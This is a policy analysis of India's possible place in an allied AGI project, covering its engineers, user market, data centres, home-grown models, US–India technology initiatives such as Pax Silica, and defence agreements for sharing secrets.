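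Evaluation and data work would create fewer security problems. Indian teams could write test questions, check answers, clean training data, and look for failures in India's 22 national languages, which an American team would struggle to cover. They could test a model through a restricted connection without holding its weights. This would fit the non-founding place that the Forethought draft leaves open to India. But even restricted access to a dangerous model needs supervision, and AI might eventually do many of these tasks.

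### How much the numbers are worth when AI writes code

India's software engineers, its largest group, are also the most exposed to AI that writes code. Suri calls India "very vulnerable" because IT services have been a huge employer for two or three decades and many other jobs depend on them. Shares in some of India's largest IT firms fell sharply in early 2026 after Anthropic released new tools for its AI system, Claude. Stanford HAI reports that employment among the youngest software developers has declined since 2024, even as AI hiring has grown overall. It also reports that computer science enrolment at American four-year universities fell by 11% between 2024 and 2025.

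At the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, OpenAI and Anthropic announced partnerships with Indian IT services firms to bring their models into large companies. Suri thinks this shows that the AI companies still need help to reach business customers. He nonetheless expects hiring to level off, because the firms may keep their clients but do smaller projects with fewer people. Stanford HAI finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but the evidence for the whole economy is still early and mixed.

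The fall in junior hiring matters more for an AGI project than the mixed figures for the whole economy, because a laboratory can adopt coding tools much faster than a bank. If one engineer with good tools can do the work of several, a project has less use for India's huge supply of coders and more for people who can decide what to build and tell whether the result works. India has far fewer of these people than it has coders.

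India's AI engineers and researchers are worth most to the project before AGI arrives, because AGI as Forethought defines it would do research and evaluation more cheaply than they can. Unlike the members of the original Intelsat, which could wait for better terms, India would therefore do better to settle its terms early and to take payment in equity or access to chips, which could still be valuable when the project no longer needed Indian engineers.

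## India's market, data centres and home-grown models

India's users could become more valuable to an AGI project as its engineers become less so. A system able to do most paid work would need customers, and India has more than 1.4 billion people. For now, Indians use American AI products heavily but pay very little for them, which limits what New Delhi can ask in return for access to its users.

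### Many users, little revenue

In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week, making India ChatGPT's second-largest market after the United States, according to The Indian Express' *India becomes ChatGPT’s second-biggest market with 100 million weekly users*. Altman has since told an Indian podcaster that India has overtaken the United States, NDTV Profit's *What Makes India ChatGPT's Biggest Market?* reports. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, also ranks India first and says its weekly users have doubled since January, but he gives no count, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026).

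If the January figure was close to February's 100 million, India now has about 200 million weekly users, a sixth of the 1.2 billion people OpenAI says its products reach each week. Growth may be slowing. *OpenAI's India test* (Mathur, 2026) reported in April that Indian users had quadrupled in a year. By October they had doubled in a year, according to an OpenAI executive interviewed in *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (Abrar, 2026).

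The best figures on revenue come from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. *India witnesses 16% of total global downloads of Gen AI apps* (Das Gupta, 2026) reports its results for 2025. Indians accounted for 16% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps and 6 billion of the 48 billion hours people spent in them, but less than 1% of revenue from in-app purchases ($48 million of $5 billion). That is about 0.8 cents per hour of use in India, compared with about 10 cents worldwide. The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads* gives a higher Sensor Tower figure for India's share of downloads, nearly 20%, but also puts India's share of revenue at about 1%.

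In-app purchases don't include sales to businesses. Rahul Agarwalla, a venture investor, told Mathur that OpenAI and its competitors already earn "not insubstantial" revenues from Indian companies. The companies have also chosen to charge individuals very little. OpenAI introduced a cheaper subscription at 399 rupees (under $5) and then made it free for a year in India, while Google gave Indian students its AI Pro plan for free. Indian in-app revenue grew by 240% in 2025, but from a base of roughly $14 million.

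### What the market can buy

A government can use access to its consumers as bargaining power if it can credibly shut a seller out, and if the seller would lose more than the consumers. India meets the first condition, since it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020. It does much less well on the second, because if it had blocked every American AI app in 2025, their makers would have lost about 1% of their in-app revenue, while Indian students and programmers would have lost tools they rely on. Few users had already moved to the obvious substitute, the Chinese app DeepSeek, since it ranked only eighth in Indian downloads.

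Losing Indian usage would probably hurt the companies more than losing Indian revenue. Agarwalla argues that heavy use shows AI companies what problems people are trying to solve, which helps them improve their products. OpenAI's recent behaviour supports this argument. Abrar reports that the company is exploring a distinct version of its products for India, designed more around voice, Android phones and unreliable connections. It is also studying conversations that mix Hindi and English, and has added Hindi voices.

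India got these changes, and the low prices, because they suit OpenAI. They don't give the Indian government any say over how OpenAI trains its models, or any right to buy chips. A joint AGI project would answer mainly to governments, and the US government, unlike OpenAI, doesn't earn subscription revenue from Indian users. It would care about those users if American companies lobbied on their behalf, or if it wanted India to use American AI rather than Chinese AI. The Quad's small accelerator for trusted AI suggests some interest in the latter.

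AGI would change this calculation, because the $48 million is what Indians pay for chatbots and similar apps, whereas a system that could do most jobs would compete for India's entire wage bill. A project that had spent $1 trillion on a training run would badly want to sell to that market. But refusing AGI would cost India far more than refusing a chatbot, because Indian firms would have to compete with foreign firms that used it. India's threat to stay out would therefore work best before AGI arrived, while India could still manage without it and the project was trying to convince investors that it would have customers.

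### Who owns the data centres

Foreign companies are paying for much of the computing power planned in India. The table lists five projects. The figures for Microsoft and for Neysa, an Indian AI computing company, come from WrittenlyHub's *Sam Altman* (2026) and deserve more caution than the others. GPUs are the specialised chips that do most AI work.

| Project | Size | Who pays or owns it | Status when reported | Source |
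|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission's computing facility | 38,000 GPUs | Indian government programme | in place, early 2026 | Joshi |
| Supercomputer from G42 and Cerebras | 8 exaflops | Emirati capital | formal agreement, May 2026 | Joshi |
| HyperVault data centres | 100 megawatts at first, possibly 1 gigawatt | Tata Consultancy Services, with OpenAI as first customer | planned | EconoTimes |
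| Neysa | more than 20,000 GPUs | Blackstone, as majority owner | $600 million raised | WrittenlyHub |
| Microsoft's AI infrastructure | $17.5 billion over 2026–29 | Microsoft | committed | WrittenlyHub |

Only the first of these was in place when the sources described it. HyperVault could soon be larger. If an advanced chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, 100 megawatts would run about 67,000 chips. OpenAI, as the first customer, could then have more computing power in India than the Indian government's programme.

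Power and water limit how far data centres can grow. A 1-gigawatt site running all year uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours of electricity, and it needs a reliable supply even on summer evenings, when households turn on their air conditioners. Operators in a hot country can cool the machines by evaporating water, or use less water and more electricity. An Indian state that wanted such a site would have to provide the water or the extra electricity without leaving its residents short.

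Hosting data centres can bring a country influence, as the United Arab Emirates has shown. In 2023 the Biden administration put the UAE on an export restrictions list because of its close ties to Chinese technology companies. According to Joshi, the UAE then reduced its reliance on Chinese technology, adopted security standards closer to America's, and secured access to advanced AI by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms.

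India could copy the UAE's hosting of data centres more easily than its investment in AI. The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, more than a hundred times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. The UAE also became more dependent on Washington in the process, and India's foreign policy tries to avoid such dependence.

The supercomputer from G42, the Emirati state-backed technology group, offers India a different arrangement. It will use Emirati money and chips from the American company Cerebras, but it will operate under Indian rules, including the requirement to keep data in India. Joshi calls this "managed interdependence", meaning that a country accepts some foreign dependence while building up its own capacity where it can. India would still need American permission for the chips. G42 reportedly plans to build, own and operate similar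 facilities for other governments, so India may not own the machine.

### India's own models

The Indian government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with about $1.2 billion to spend over five years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get*. That is roughly as much per day as the mission has to spend per year, on average.

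Private money doesn't close the gap. Joshi reports that India's sovereign AI sector has raised more than $5.5 billion since the mission began, spread across 1,700 firms, or about $3.2 million each. The total would not pay for the leading training run of 2028, which the bridge-power memo expects to cost $6.6 billion.

The mission has more chips than the German supercomputer in the memo, but fewer than half as many as the EU plans for each of its gigafactories. The leading cluster that the memo projects for 2028 would cost about 17 times the mission's whole budget. Even if all its GPUs matched an H100, the mission would have only about 3.5% of the American total for October 2025. This comparison somewhat understates India's position, because the American total isn't limited to one government programme.

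Running continuously at its full rated speed of 8 exaflops, or 8 × 10^18 operations a second, the G42 machine could match the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about a month. It would need about four years to reach 10^27 operations, the level above which members of Intelsat for AGI would need the project's approval. Real machines don't sustain their full rated speed, so both would take longer in practice. Accepting the limit would therefore constrain India little in the near term, since its public machines couldn't cross it in any useful time. It would constrain India more later if the country acquired much larger clusters and still had to ask for permission.

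Indian developers have concentrated on models for people whom American systems serve poorly. The best-known projects, Sarvam and BharatGen, both have government backing. Sarvam's system handles text, speech and images and supports all 22 national languages. Joshi reports that rural patients use it to get medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp, even on slow connections. This is evidence that the model is useful, but it doesn't show how the model compares with American ones on difficult reasoning or coding, which would matter more to an AGI project.

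The Takshashila Institution, an Indian public policy centre, thinks that many useful applications don't need a frontier model. Its example is an app that helps farmers deal with crop pests. A specialised model trained on local crops identifies the pest from a photograph, and a small language model lets the farmer ask about it in her own language. The main obstacle is that in many cases nobody has yet collected the necessary records of local soils, weather and crop diseases.

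Takshashila also warns that a government can pay for a model that nobody uses. Developers often ignore good open-source models because they are hard to find or install. Takshashila suggests that Indian developers should be free to build on publicly funded AI models.

India depends on the US most for chips. American firms supplied all 38,000 of the mission's GPUs. India has spent heavily on domestic semiconductor manufacturing, but Joshi finds limited results so far. Dependence on American chips is common, since Nvidia supplied the GPUs for 52% of the AI infrastructure projects worldwide that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracked. Still, it means American export rules affect nearly everything India builds in AI.

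### Building or bargaining

Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, told the Hindustan Times shortly before the February 2026 summit that India is "not...into the race for artificial general intelligence." His priority is to build systems that work for India's whole population, rather than models with trillions of parameters (Sharma 2026, *Not in AGI race, sovereignty is our aim*).

This could make India an easier partner. A country that doesn't plan to build AGI gives up less by promising not to, and other members would have less reason to suspect it of joining to copy the technology. But it also weakens India's bargaining position, because it can't credibly threaten to build a rival system if it dislikes the terms. The statement also doesn't rule out joining a project that someone else leads. Singh was describing how the mission would spend its own budget, and buying a 1% share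 of an allied project is a different decision from racing OpenAI.

Indian analysts disagree about how much of the technology the country needs to build itself. Suri wants India to work towards its own breakthrough. Takshashila thinks sovereignty should mean making decisions about technology in India's national interest, which doesn't require India to make everything itself. It would be content with competition among a few frontier companies from several countries, even if none were Indian. Indian users could then choose an American, open-source or Indian model, depending on the task.

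India could rely on bargaining power, since it already has the users and can't afford to build frontier models. But a buyer with no alternative has to accept the seller's terms. Even a mediocre Indian model would limit how much India lost by walking away, provided the model was good enough to keep hospitals, schools and government offices working.

Open-source models are a cheaper alternative, and Takshashila relies on them heavily, but an AGI project could take them away. The Forethought design's training limit would also apply to open-source developers. Companies could still publish smaller models, but these would fall further behind the project's own. India would have the most bargaining power before it accepted such a rule, and it could reasonably ask for a promise of access to the project's models in return.

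### An Indian site for the project

The Forethought design divides the project's computing power between the United States and the other founding countries, so the project couldn't build in India, even though India's land, users and foreign investors might make it an attractive site. India could still host data centres that run finished models for customers, which would be closer to what OpenAI plans with HyperVault.

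Such a site would put the models near what may be their largest group of users and make it easier to comply with Indian rules on where data must stay. Indian teams could test the models there in languages that American engineers don't speak. The site would also give the Indian government something visible to show voters for its money. NDTV Profit reports that Altman told the podcaster Raj Shamani that Americans are "unusually negative" about AI compared with the rest of the world. If that mood made it harder to build data centres in the United States, sites abroad would become more valuable.

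The main risk is that a spy or a dishonest employee could steal the model from an Indian site without going near the American laboratory that trained it, because a data centre that runs a model normally has to hold its weights. The host government could also seize the machines or cut off their power during a dispute, and another clash with Pakistan could endanger the site. The same companies already plan to serve their commercial models from India, but losing a model that millions of people can already use is less serious than losing one that the project has kept secret.

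That distinction would matter less after AGI, when the finished model would be the most valuable thing to steal. The project could respond by running only older models in India and serving the newest ones from abroad. Indian users might hardly notice a delay of a few months, but the Indian government would be funding a project that didn't trust it with the newest models.

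## US–India technology initiatives from 2023 to 2026

If an AGI project had a data centre in India or an Indian team testing its models, the US and Indian governments would need to agree on who may see and use the technology. Since 2023 they have worked on smaller versions of this problem through a series of initiatives, whose names changed with the politics. None of these initiatives sets up an AGI project, but they show what the two governments have promised each other on technology and how much of it they have done.

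### iCET and INDUS-X

President Biden and Prime Minister Modi announced the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in 2022. Their national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, launched it in Washington at the end of January 2023, as ThePrint reported in *India, US launch iCET, elevate strategic partnership*. Sharing military technology usually takes approval from several departments on each side, and an adviser who works directly for the head of government can push them to act. But this made iCET depend on who held the office. Sullivan left in January 2025, and Trump and Modi replaced iCET less than four weeks later.

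The White House listed six fields of cooperation, according to The American Bazaar: innovation, defence technology, semiconductor supply chains, space, scientific and engineering talent, and telecommunications. AI was not listed separately. The most concrete item concerned General Electric's application to make jet engines in India for Indian-built aircraft. Swarajya's *GE seeks US nod for joint jet engine production in India* quotes Washington's promise of "an expeditious review". Few countries can build modern fighter engines, so the application tested whether the United States would share closely guarded manufacturing knowledge with a country that is not an ally.

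Later in 2023 the two defence ministries started INDUS-X, which connects American and Indian defence companies, investors and universities to develop equipment for both militaries. When Trump and Modi met in Washington on 13 February 2025, they called INDUS-X successful and announced INDUS Innovation, a programme modelled on it for space and energy. Their *India - U.S. Joint Statement* (2025) gives no figures for contracts or products resulting from INDUS-X.

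### TRUST and the AI roadmap

At the same meeting the two leaders replaced iCET with TRUST, short for "Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology". TRUST kept iCET's work on chips, AI and quantum computing and added critical minerals and biotechnology. The national security advisers still steer it jointly, according to *US - India TRUST Initiative*, a page from India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser.

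Its main AI promise was a roadmap, due by the end of 2025, for building large-scale AI infrastructure "of US origin" that India would host and use. The two governments would work with companies to identify what was holding up financing, construction, power supply and network connections, and then set milestones. They also promised to cooperate on access to processors, subject to any controls the technology needed.

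One obstacle was a Biden-era US export rule that capped how much of their computing power American cloud companies could place in any one country. In April 2025 a Carnegie Endowment policy agenda for the roadmap warned that the rule might interfere with the companies' plans for India. The Trump administration withdrew the rule a month later. The Indian government's page on the roadmap lists no milestones, with only a note that they "were expected by end 2025".

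Microsoft and OpenAI have gone ahead with plans for India without a published roadmap, so its absence has probably done India little commercial harm. It matters more as evidence of how well the two governments can reach agreement, because they had set their own deadline for the roadmap, and a plan for data centres is much easier to agree on than the rules of an AGI project.

### India's late entry to Pax Silica

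The State Department, rather than the national security advisers, runs Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it. It began with a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, where Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States signed a declaration.

India did not initially join Pax Silica, which drew sharp political criticism, according to The Tribune's *Pax Silica entry a historic milestone for US-India partnership*. A few days later, Helberg told reporters that people were wrong to blame political tensions and called India a "highly strategic potential partner", according to IANS's *US says India remains 'key partner' despite not joining Pax Silica*. The suspicion was reasonable, since the two governments were then in a dispute over tariffs and Russian oil.

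In January 2026 the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would receive an invitation to Pax Silica, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined. India signed on 20 February, ten weeks after the coalition's launch, during the AI summit in New Delhi and as the tariff dispute was easing. Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition* (2026) lists the signatories as Gor, Helberg and S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's electronics ministry. On the same day the two countries signed a bilateral addendum, the India–US AI Opportunity Partnership.

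These officials deal with trade, investment and industry. An AGI project would also involve secrets, so it would probably have to go back to the national security advisers, who can still work through TRUST.

### What India signed in February

Helberg called the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely an agreement on paper", according to the Hindustan Times article *US Under Secretary Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica* (2026). Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called it "non-binding", and the text supports that description. The declaration, which Japan's foreign ministry published together with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is about two pages long. The signatories "encourage", "support", "seek" and "intend", but they accept no duty that another signatory could enforce. They set no deadlines, create no secretariat and contribute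 no money.

The signatories "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to everything that goes into the AI economy. That could be valuable to India, but the text does not define a trusted partner or specify a number of chips, and it only commits signatories to try to provide access.

The passage closest to an AGI project lists areas where the signatories encourage partnerships, including "frontier foundation models", software, networks, chips, manufacturing, transport, minerals and energy. A joint training run would count as such a partnership, but so would an Indian company paying to use an American model, which already happens without a declaration.

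The AI Opportunity Partnership is a little firmer on regulation. Both sides "pledge" to adopt rules that promote innovation and investment, according to the text in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026). They are vaguer on computing power than they were a year earlier. In February 2025 the two countries said they "will work together" on data centres, access to processors and new models. In February 2026 they repeated this almost word for word, but with "intend to work together". They also dropped the earlier reference to protecting the technology, along with the roadmap and its deadline.

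The two governments want the private sector to drive AI, which also fits poorly with the published designs for a joint project. Intelsat for AGI proposes barring companies from training the largest models without permission, which is hard to reconcile with their pledge to let builders "test, deploy, and scale rapidly". But the governments also agree that "the failure to lead" in AI is a significant risk for the free world, and an Indian or American official could use that as an argument for an allied project.

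The table compares the wording India has signed with the place Forethought's draft treaty would offer it as a non-founding member.

| Subject | Signed by India in 2026 | Proposed for a non-founding member |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | other signatories will "endeavor" to provide access | a right to buy frontier chips |
| Frontier models | signatories "encourage" partnerships | a share of one project's profits, and votes in proportion to equity |
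| Private training | the private sector should drive AI | project approval above 10^27 FLOP |
| Protecting technology | each country enforces its own policies and cooperates with the others | project oversight of large training runs |
| Leaving or breaking the rules | no penalty | loss of trade in AI products unless the country stays in good standing |

India gave up almost nothing by signing in February, and it got no guarantee in return. Joining an AGI project would require it to give up much more freedom, so its signature is weak evidence of whether it would accept a place in one.

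### The June summit and the San Francisco Declaration

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, discussed AI and critical minerals with Helberg in Washington in April, according to Onmanorama's *India, US deepen tech ties under Pax Silica* (2026). Nine parties joined the coalition at its second summit in Washington on 25 June, Jewish Insider reported in *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). They included Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands and brought the total to more than 20 countries, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

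After the summit, an Indian reporter asked Helberg about New Delhi's role, and he replied that "India has the potential to be a comprehensive partner" (IANS, *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch*, 2026). He mentioned making chips, processing minerals and supporting software developers, but not building AI models together. The word "potential" suggests that he did not yet regard India as a comprehensive partner.

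By then, some of what India had obtained bilaterally was on offer to other countries. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is a version of the US–India text for several countries. It is close to the original, but endorses "innovation, and fair competition" where India and the United States had endorsed "free enterprise".

A smaller group met in San Francisco on 15 November 2026 and signed a further declaration. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, described it as a meeting of the coalition's founders. The ten signatories were the seven governments from the first summit plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. Germany and the Netherlands, which would be founders of Forethought's proposed AGI project, did not sign. India therefore ranks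 higher in Pax Silica than in the published AGI designs, although Pax Silica gives its founders no votes or vetoes.

The text, which Tulsa Today printed in full, mostly defines what the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" covers the ports, communications, energy systems and digital platforms on which AI supply chains rely. A frontier model's weights would almost certainly count as a sensitive technology, since they are software that an intelligence service would want to steal. If the ten countries ever tried to agree on how to guard weights, this definition would be a natural starting point.

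They haven't yet agreed on that or on any other specific protection. The Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* reported that the signatories would share a list of high-priority technologies, but the declaration contains only the two definitions and does not name the hostile actors. Leaving them unnamed was probably necessary to get ten signatures, because India avoids calling China an adversary and buys weapons from Russia.

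At the end of the text, the ten governments describe themselves as "aligned partners", a surprising phrase for India to sign given that Nehru's foreign policy rejected alignment. Its significance is limited, since the alignment concerns the safety of supply chains and creates no duty to defend anyone. Still, an Indian government that objected to the word on principle could have asked for another. The signatories did accommodate some governments' vocabulary, in a footnote explaining that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence.

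### The working groups

In January 2026 Helberg had promised "functional working groups" that would draw on each country's expertise, in remarks that the Hudson Institute published in *Pax Silica*. Ten months later, the San Francisco signatories resolved to set them up. The State Department's note on the declaration proposes five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation;
- the adoption of AI in key sectors;
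- cooperation across the AI supply chain;
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security;
- AI security and resilience.

None of the five groups would develop a model. The group on security and resilience matters most for an AGI project because Indian officials lack a record of handling sensitive AI questions alongside Americans, Japanese and Britons, and the group could give them one. The group on AI adoption would suit India's strengths better but would do little to show that India can keep secrets.

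Neither the declaration nor the State Department's note specifies who will chair the groups. A chair can set the agenda and decide which drafts members discuss, so chairing a group would give India some influence. India could not make other members accept a result, however, because the declaration has no procedure for binding decisions. Helberg is due in India from 5 to 7 December 2026 to promote Pax Silica, and the two governments could use the visit to settle India's part in the groups.

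### What the two governments delivered

The best-documented successes are in space. In February 2025 Trump and Modi promised to send the first Indian astronaut to the International Space Station and to launch NISAR, a radar satellite that maps changes in the Earth's surface. The astronaut flew in June, and the satellite launched in July. Each country's space agency built one of NISAR's two radars, so they could make one satellite without sharing all their designs. An AGI project could divide some of its work, such as testing, similarly.

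Arms sales have also gone well. India agreed in October 2024 to buy 31 American MQ-9B drones, and the February 2025 statement lists transport aircraft, helicopters, missiles and howitzers already in Indian service. Selling India a finished drone reveals much less about how it works than building one with India would.

Joint manufacturing has gone more slowly. GE and India's state-owned aircraft maker signed a memorandum on the jet engines in June 2023, but when the two countries' leaders listed their joint production plans in February 2025, they named the Javelin anti-tank missile and the Stryker armoured vehicle and left out the engines. In September 2024 Biden and Modi announced a chip plant in India to make sensors and power electronics for defence and other uses, with the US Space Force as a technology partner. The joint texts of February 2025, February 2026 and November 2026 all discuss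 semiconductors or supply chains that include them, but none mentions the plant. Governments usually advertise a factory that is going well, so the omission is some evidence of failure. It is weak evidence, because a company can keep working on a project after leaders stop mentioning it.

| Promise | Made | Latest recorded step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE jet engines made in India | January 2023 | leaders omitted engines from their 2025 production plans | Swarajya; *India - U.S. Joint Statement* |
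| AI infrastructure roadmap | February 2025 | Indian government page lists no milestones | Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser |
| Maritime and anti-drone systems from the US firm Anduril and India's Mahindra | February 2025 | companies formed a partnership | *India - U.S. Joint Statement* |
| Pax Silica Fund, $250 million | March 2026 | State Department announced an intention to allocate the money | Bureaucracy Times |
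| Cargo-checking system for AI goods shipped through Panama, $50 million | June 2026 | applications closed in August | Bureaucracy Times |

The two funding pledges are small, and neither has been completed. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in the little-known outlet Bureaucracy Times, checked federal records but could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the State Department had spent. The department hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Even the full $250 million would have to serve more than 20 countries, and Microsoft alone plans to spend 70 times as much in India.

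The Panama system, called Pax Pass, is meant to verify shipments and speed them through customs. By 17 November the outlet had found no confirmed winner of the grant, though it cautioned that there might still be one. The June summit's other project was Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University for engineers and manufacturers that will begin with seminars there, according to India Gazette's *Excited to partner India*.

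In April the State Department chose the Philippines, which joined Pax Silica that month, as the site of the initiative's first infrastructure project. *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that the project is a planned industrial zone of 16.2 square kilometres. The Philippines is a US treaty ally with minerals and an electronics industry, and the site is near Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Geography alone could explain the choice, so it doesn't show that Washington puts allies first. India had joined earlier, but this didn't give it a claim on the first project.

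The table makes the record look worse than it is, since Pax Silica is only a year old and factories take years to build. But the two governments did best where each could do its own part under its own budget, or where one bought from the other. They have found it hardest to share the knowledge of how to make something, which an allied AGI project would require.

### Rare earths and the other reasons to sign

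India's strongest reason for joining Pax Silica is China's dominance of rare earths, which has little to do with AGI. Manufacturers need these metals for the powerful magnets in electric motors, hard drives and guided weapons. China accounts for about 60% of mining, 90% of processing and 94% of magnet production, according to the Hindustan Times. Processing is therefore a worse bottleneck than mining, and a country that mines its own ore might still have to send it to China for processing.

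China has shown it is willing to use this position. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two other metals important for chips, in retaliation for American chip controls. It later suspended its controls on rare earths, lithium-ion batteries and graphite anode materials, but only until 10 January 2027. If the suspension lapses, Indian makers of cars, electronics and weapons could run short of parts.

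Pax Silica offers India partners on this problem. Japan and South Korea have large electronics industries, and Australia has mines. *Pax-Silica*, an opinion article from India's ABP Live, argues that China consolidated its control by subsidising mining-related industries that other countries were glad to lose because they polluted. If that is right, a rival supply chain will need subsidies too, because a private refinery in India would have to compete with Chinese prices. The declaration's signatories promise to address non-market practices, but they don't promise to buy Indian minerals at a higher price.

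An earlier, more specific programme, launched by the US and Indian governments in February 2025, aims to recover lithium, cobalt and rare earths from the aluminium, coal, oil and gas industries. Recovery could start sooner than a new mine because these industries already exist, but it would not help much without plants to refine the recovered minerals.

Officials in Delhi also expect to gain from being seen as reliable. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said it was crucial to position India as a trusted partner in the chip supply chain, according to Free Press Journal's *Important To Position India As A Trusted Partner*. He said the chip industry would need about a million more skilled workers, which he called a big opportunity for India. On the American side, Helberg told reporters before India joined Pax Silica that India was probably the only country able to rival China in the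 breadth and depth of its workforce, IANS reported in *US says India key to Pax Silica, critical minerals*.

The coalition's language makes it easier for India to join. When the Indian reporter asked about China in June, Helberg said the problem was "over-concentration" in supply chains and was "not unique to China". India could sign a text worded that way and still meet Xi Jinping at BRICS summits.

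All these benefits depend on minerals, factories and jobs. A government could want every one of them without wanting any part in building AGI.

### The Indian case for caution

Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, welcomes India's decision to sign but doubts that India will rely on American technology as much as Washington would like. Bhandari, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie India, sees Pax Silica as the public face of an effort to spread American AI systems and contain Chinese ones, which would make India partly a customer that the United States wants to keep from buying elsewhere. Bhandari expects New Delhi to hedge, and says Washington should at least assure its partners that it won't arbitrarily withdraw technology they have adopted. The Pax Silica Declaration contains no such assurance.

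India's hedging could extend to China. India already limits Huawei's role in its telephone networks, and Bhandari expects it to treat Chinese AI suppliers the same way, for its own reasons rather than at Washington's request. Indian companies may resist because Chinese equipment is cheap. For now, such limits cost them little, because American export controls have left Chinese firms short of chips and chipmaking machines, and those firms serve domestic customers first. Pressure from Indian companies would grow if Chinese production caught up.

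India's own industry is another reason for doubt. Bhandari finds that it does modestly at nearly every layer of AI hardware, including chips, servers, storage and networking, but Indian firms are among the world's ten largest suppliers of backup power units and switchgear, which every large data centre needs. This could earn India a place in the supply chain, but an AGI project could buy switchgear on the open market without giving India a vote in the project.

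On 3 December 2026, at a conference in New Delhi co-hosted by India's foreign ministry, Olaf Schulz of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said that tariffs and uncertainty about access to frontier AI models had weakened Indian and European trust in the United States. But he warned against putting the United States "in the same box" as China, which he called a dictatorship with a record of cyber operations and economic coercion, according to Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate*. On the same panel, Linda Griffin of the software maker Mozilla advised governments to weigh the cost of switching suppliers.

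Helberg's own reasoning supports Griffin's advice. He argues that the world economy is fragile because supply chains rely on "single points of failure", and offers Pax Silica as the remedy. But India relies on American firms for its AI chips and much of the AI it uses. An Indian official who accepted Helberg's argument about magnets would have good reason to apply it to chips and models too.

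## The defence agreements that let the two governments share secrets

Pax Silica has no common rules for guarding secrets, but India and the United States have set some in a series of defence agreements that began in 2002. They wrote those rules for weapons, maps, radios and fuel, so they would have to fit the secrets of a joint AI project into the existing agreements or negotiate new ones.

### What passes under each agreement

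The first was the General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA), which the two defence ministers, Donald Rumsfeld and George Fernandes, signed in Washington on 17 January 2002. The United States was not then delivering arms to India, and Dawn's *US, India move to resume arms transfers* described the agreement as a first step towards resuming deliveries. It followed 15 years of negotiations, according to Rosen and Jackson's *The U.S.-India Defense Relationship* (2017), a legal study written for CNA, an American research organisation, under a US government contract. Rosen had earlier negotiated similar agreements for the US Navy.

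GSOMIA governs how each government handles secrets it receives from the other, but doesn't oblige either to share anything, according to the text in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (2020). The recipient must protect a secret as strictly as the sender would, use it only for the agreed purpose, and get written consent before passing it to a third country or anyone in one. Rank or a security clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to see a secret, since their official duties must also require it. A government that loses a secret, or suspects that it has, must tell the other immediately and investigate. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, but must keep protecting what it has already received.

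The agreement covers only information that the Pentagon or India's defence ministry produced, commissioned or controls. It works for a radar manual but poorly for AI, because private companies build the leading models and civilian agencies also study them.

GSOMIA refers to contractors in general, but in practice the United States could share secrets with India's state-owned defence companies and not its private ones. The Pentagon wanted private companies bound by a security agreement before it shared anything with them. In New Delhi on 4 December 2017, a Pentagon official showed officers, civil servants and executives photographs documenting China's theft of designs for advanced American fighters and drones, according to Business Standard's *US wants security pact for sharing technology with India's private sector*.

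The two governments signed an Industrial Security Annex two years later. The Hindu expected it to help American companies team up with private Indian ones on several large contracts, including one for 114 fighter jets. But the annex wasn't usable at once, and Janes later reported five days of talks on a protocol for companies to exchange classified information. A private AI developer such as Sarvam, or a data-centre owner such as Tata Consultancy Services, would need the annex to get any access to American military secrets.

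The Logistics Exchange Memorandum of Agreement (LEMOA), signed in August 2016, lets each country's ships, aircraft and troops get fuel, food, spare parts and repairs from the other and settle the account later. The ministers who signed it said that neither side has to provide support, that each request needs its own clearance, and that the memorandum creates no military bases, The Hindu reported. LEMOA would contribute almost nothing to an AI project, but it matters here because India resisted it for years before signing.

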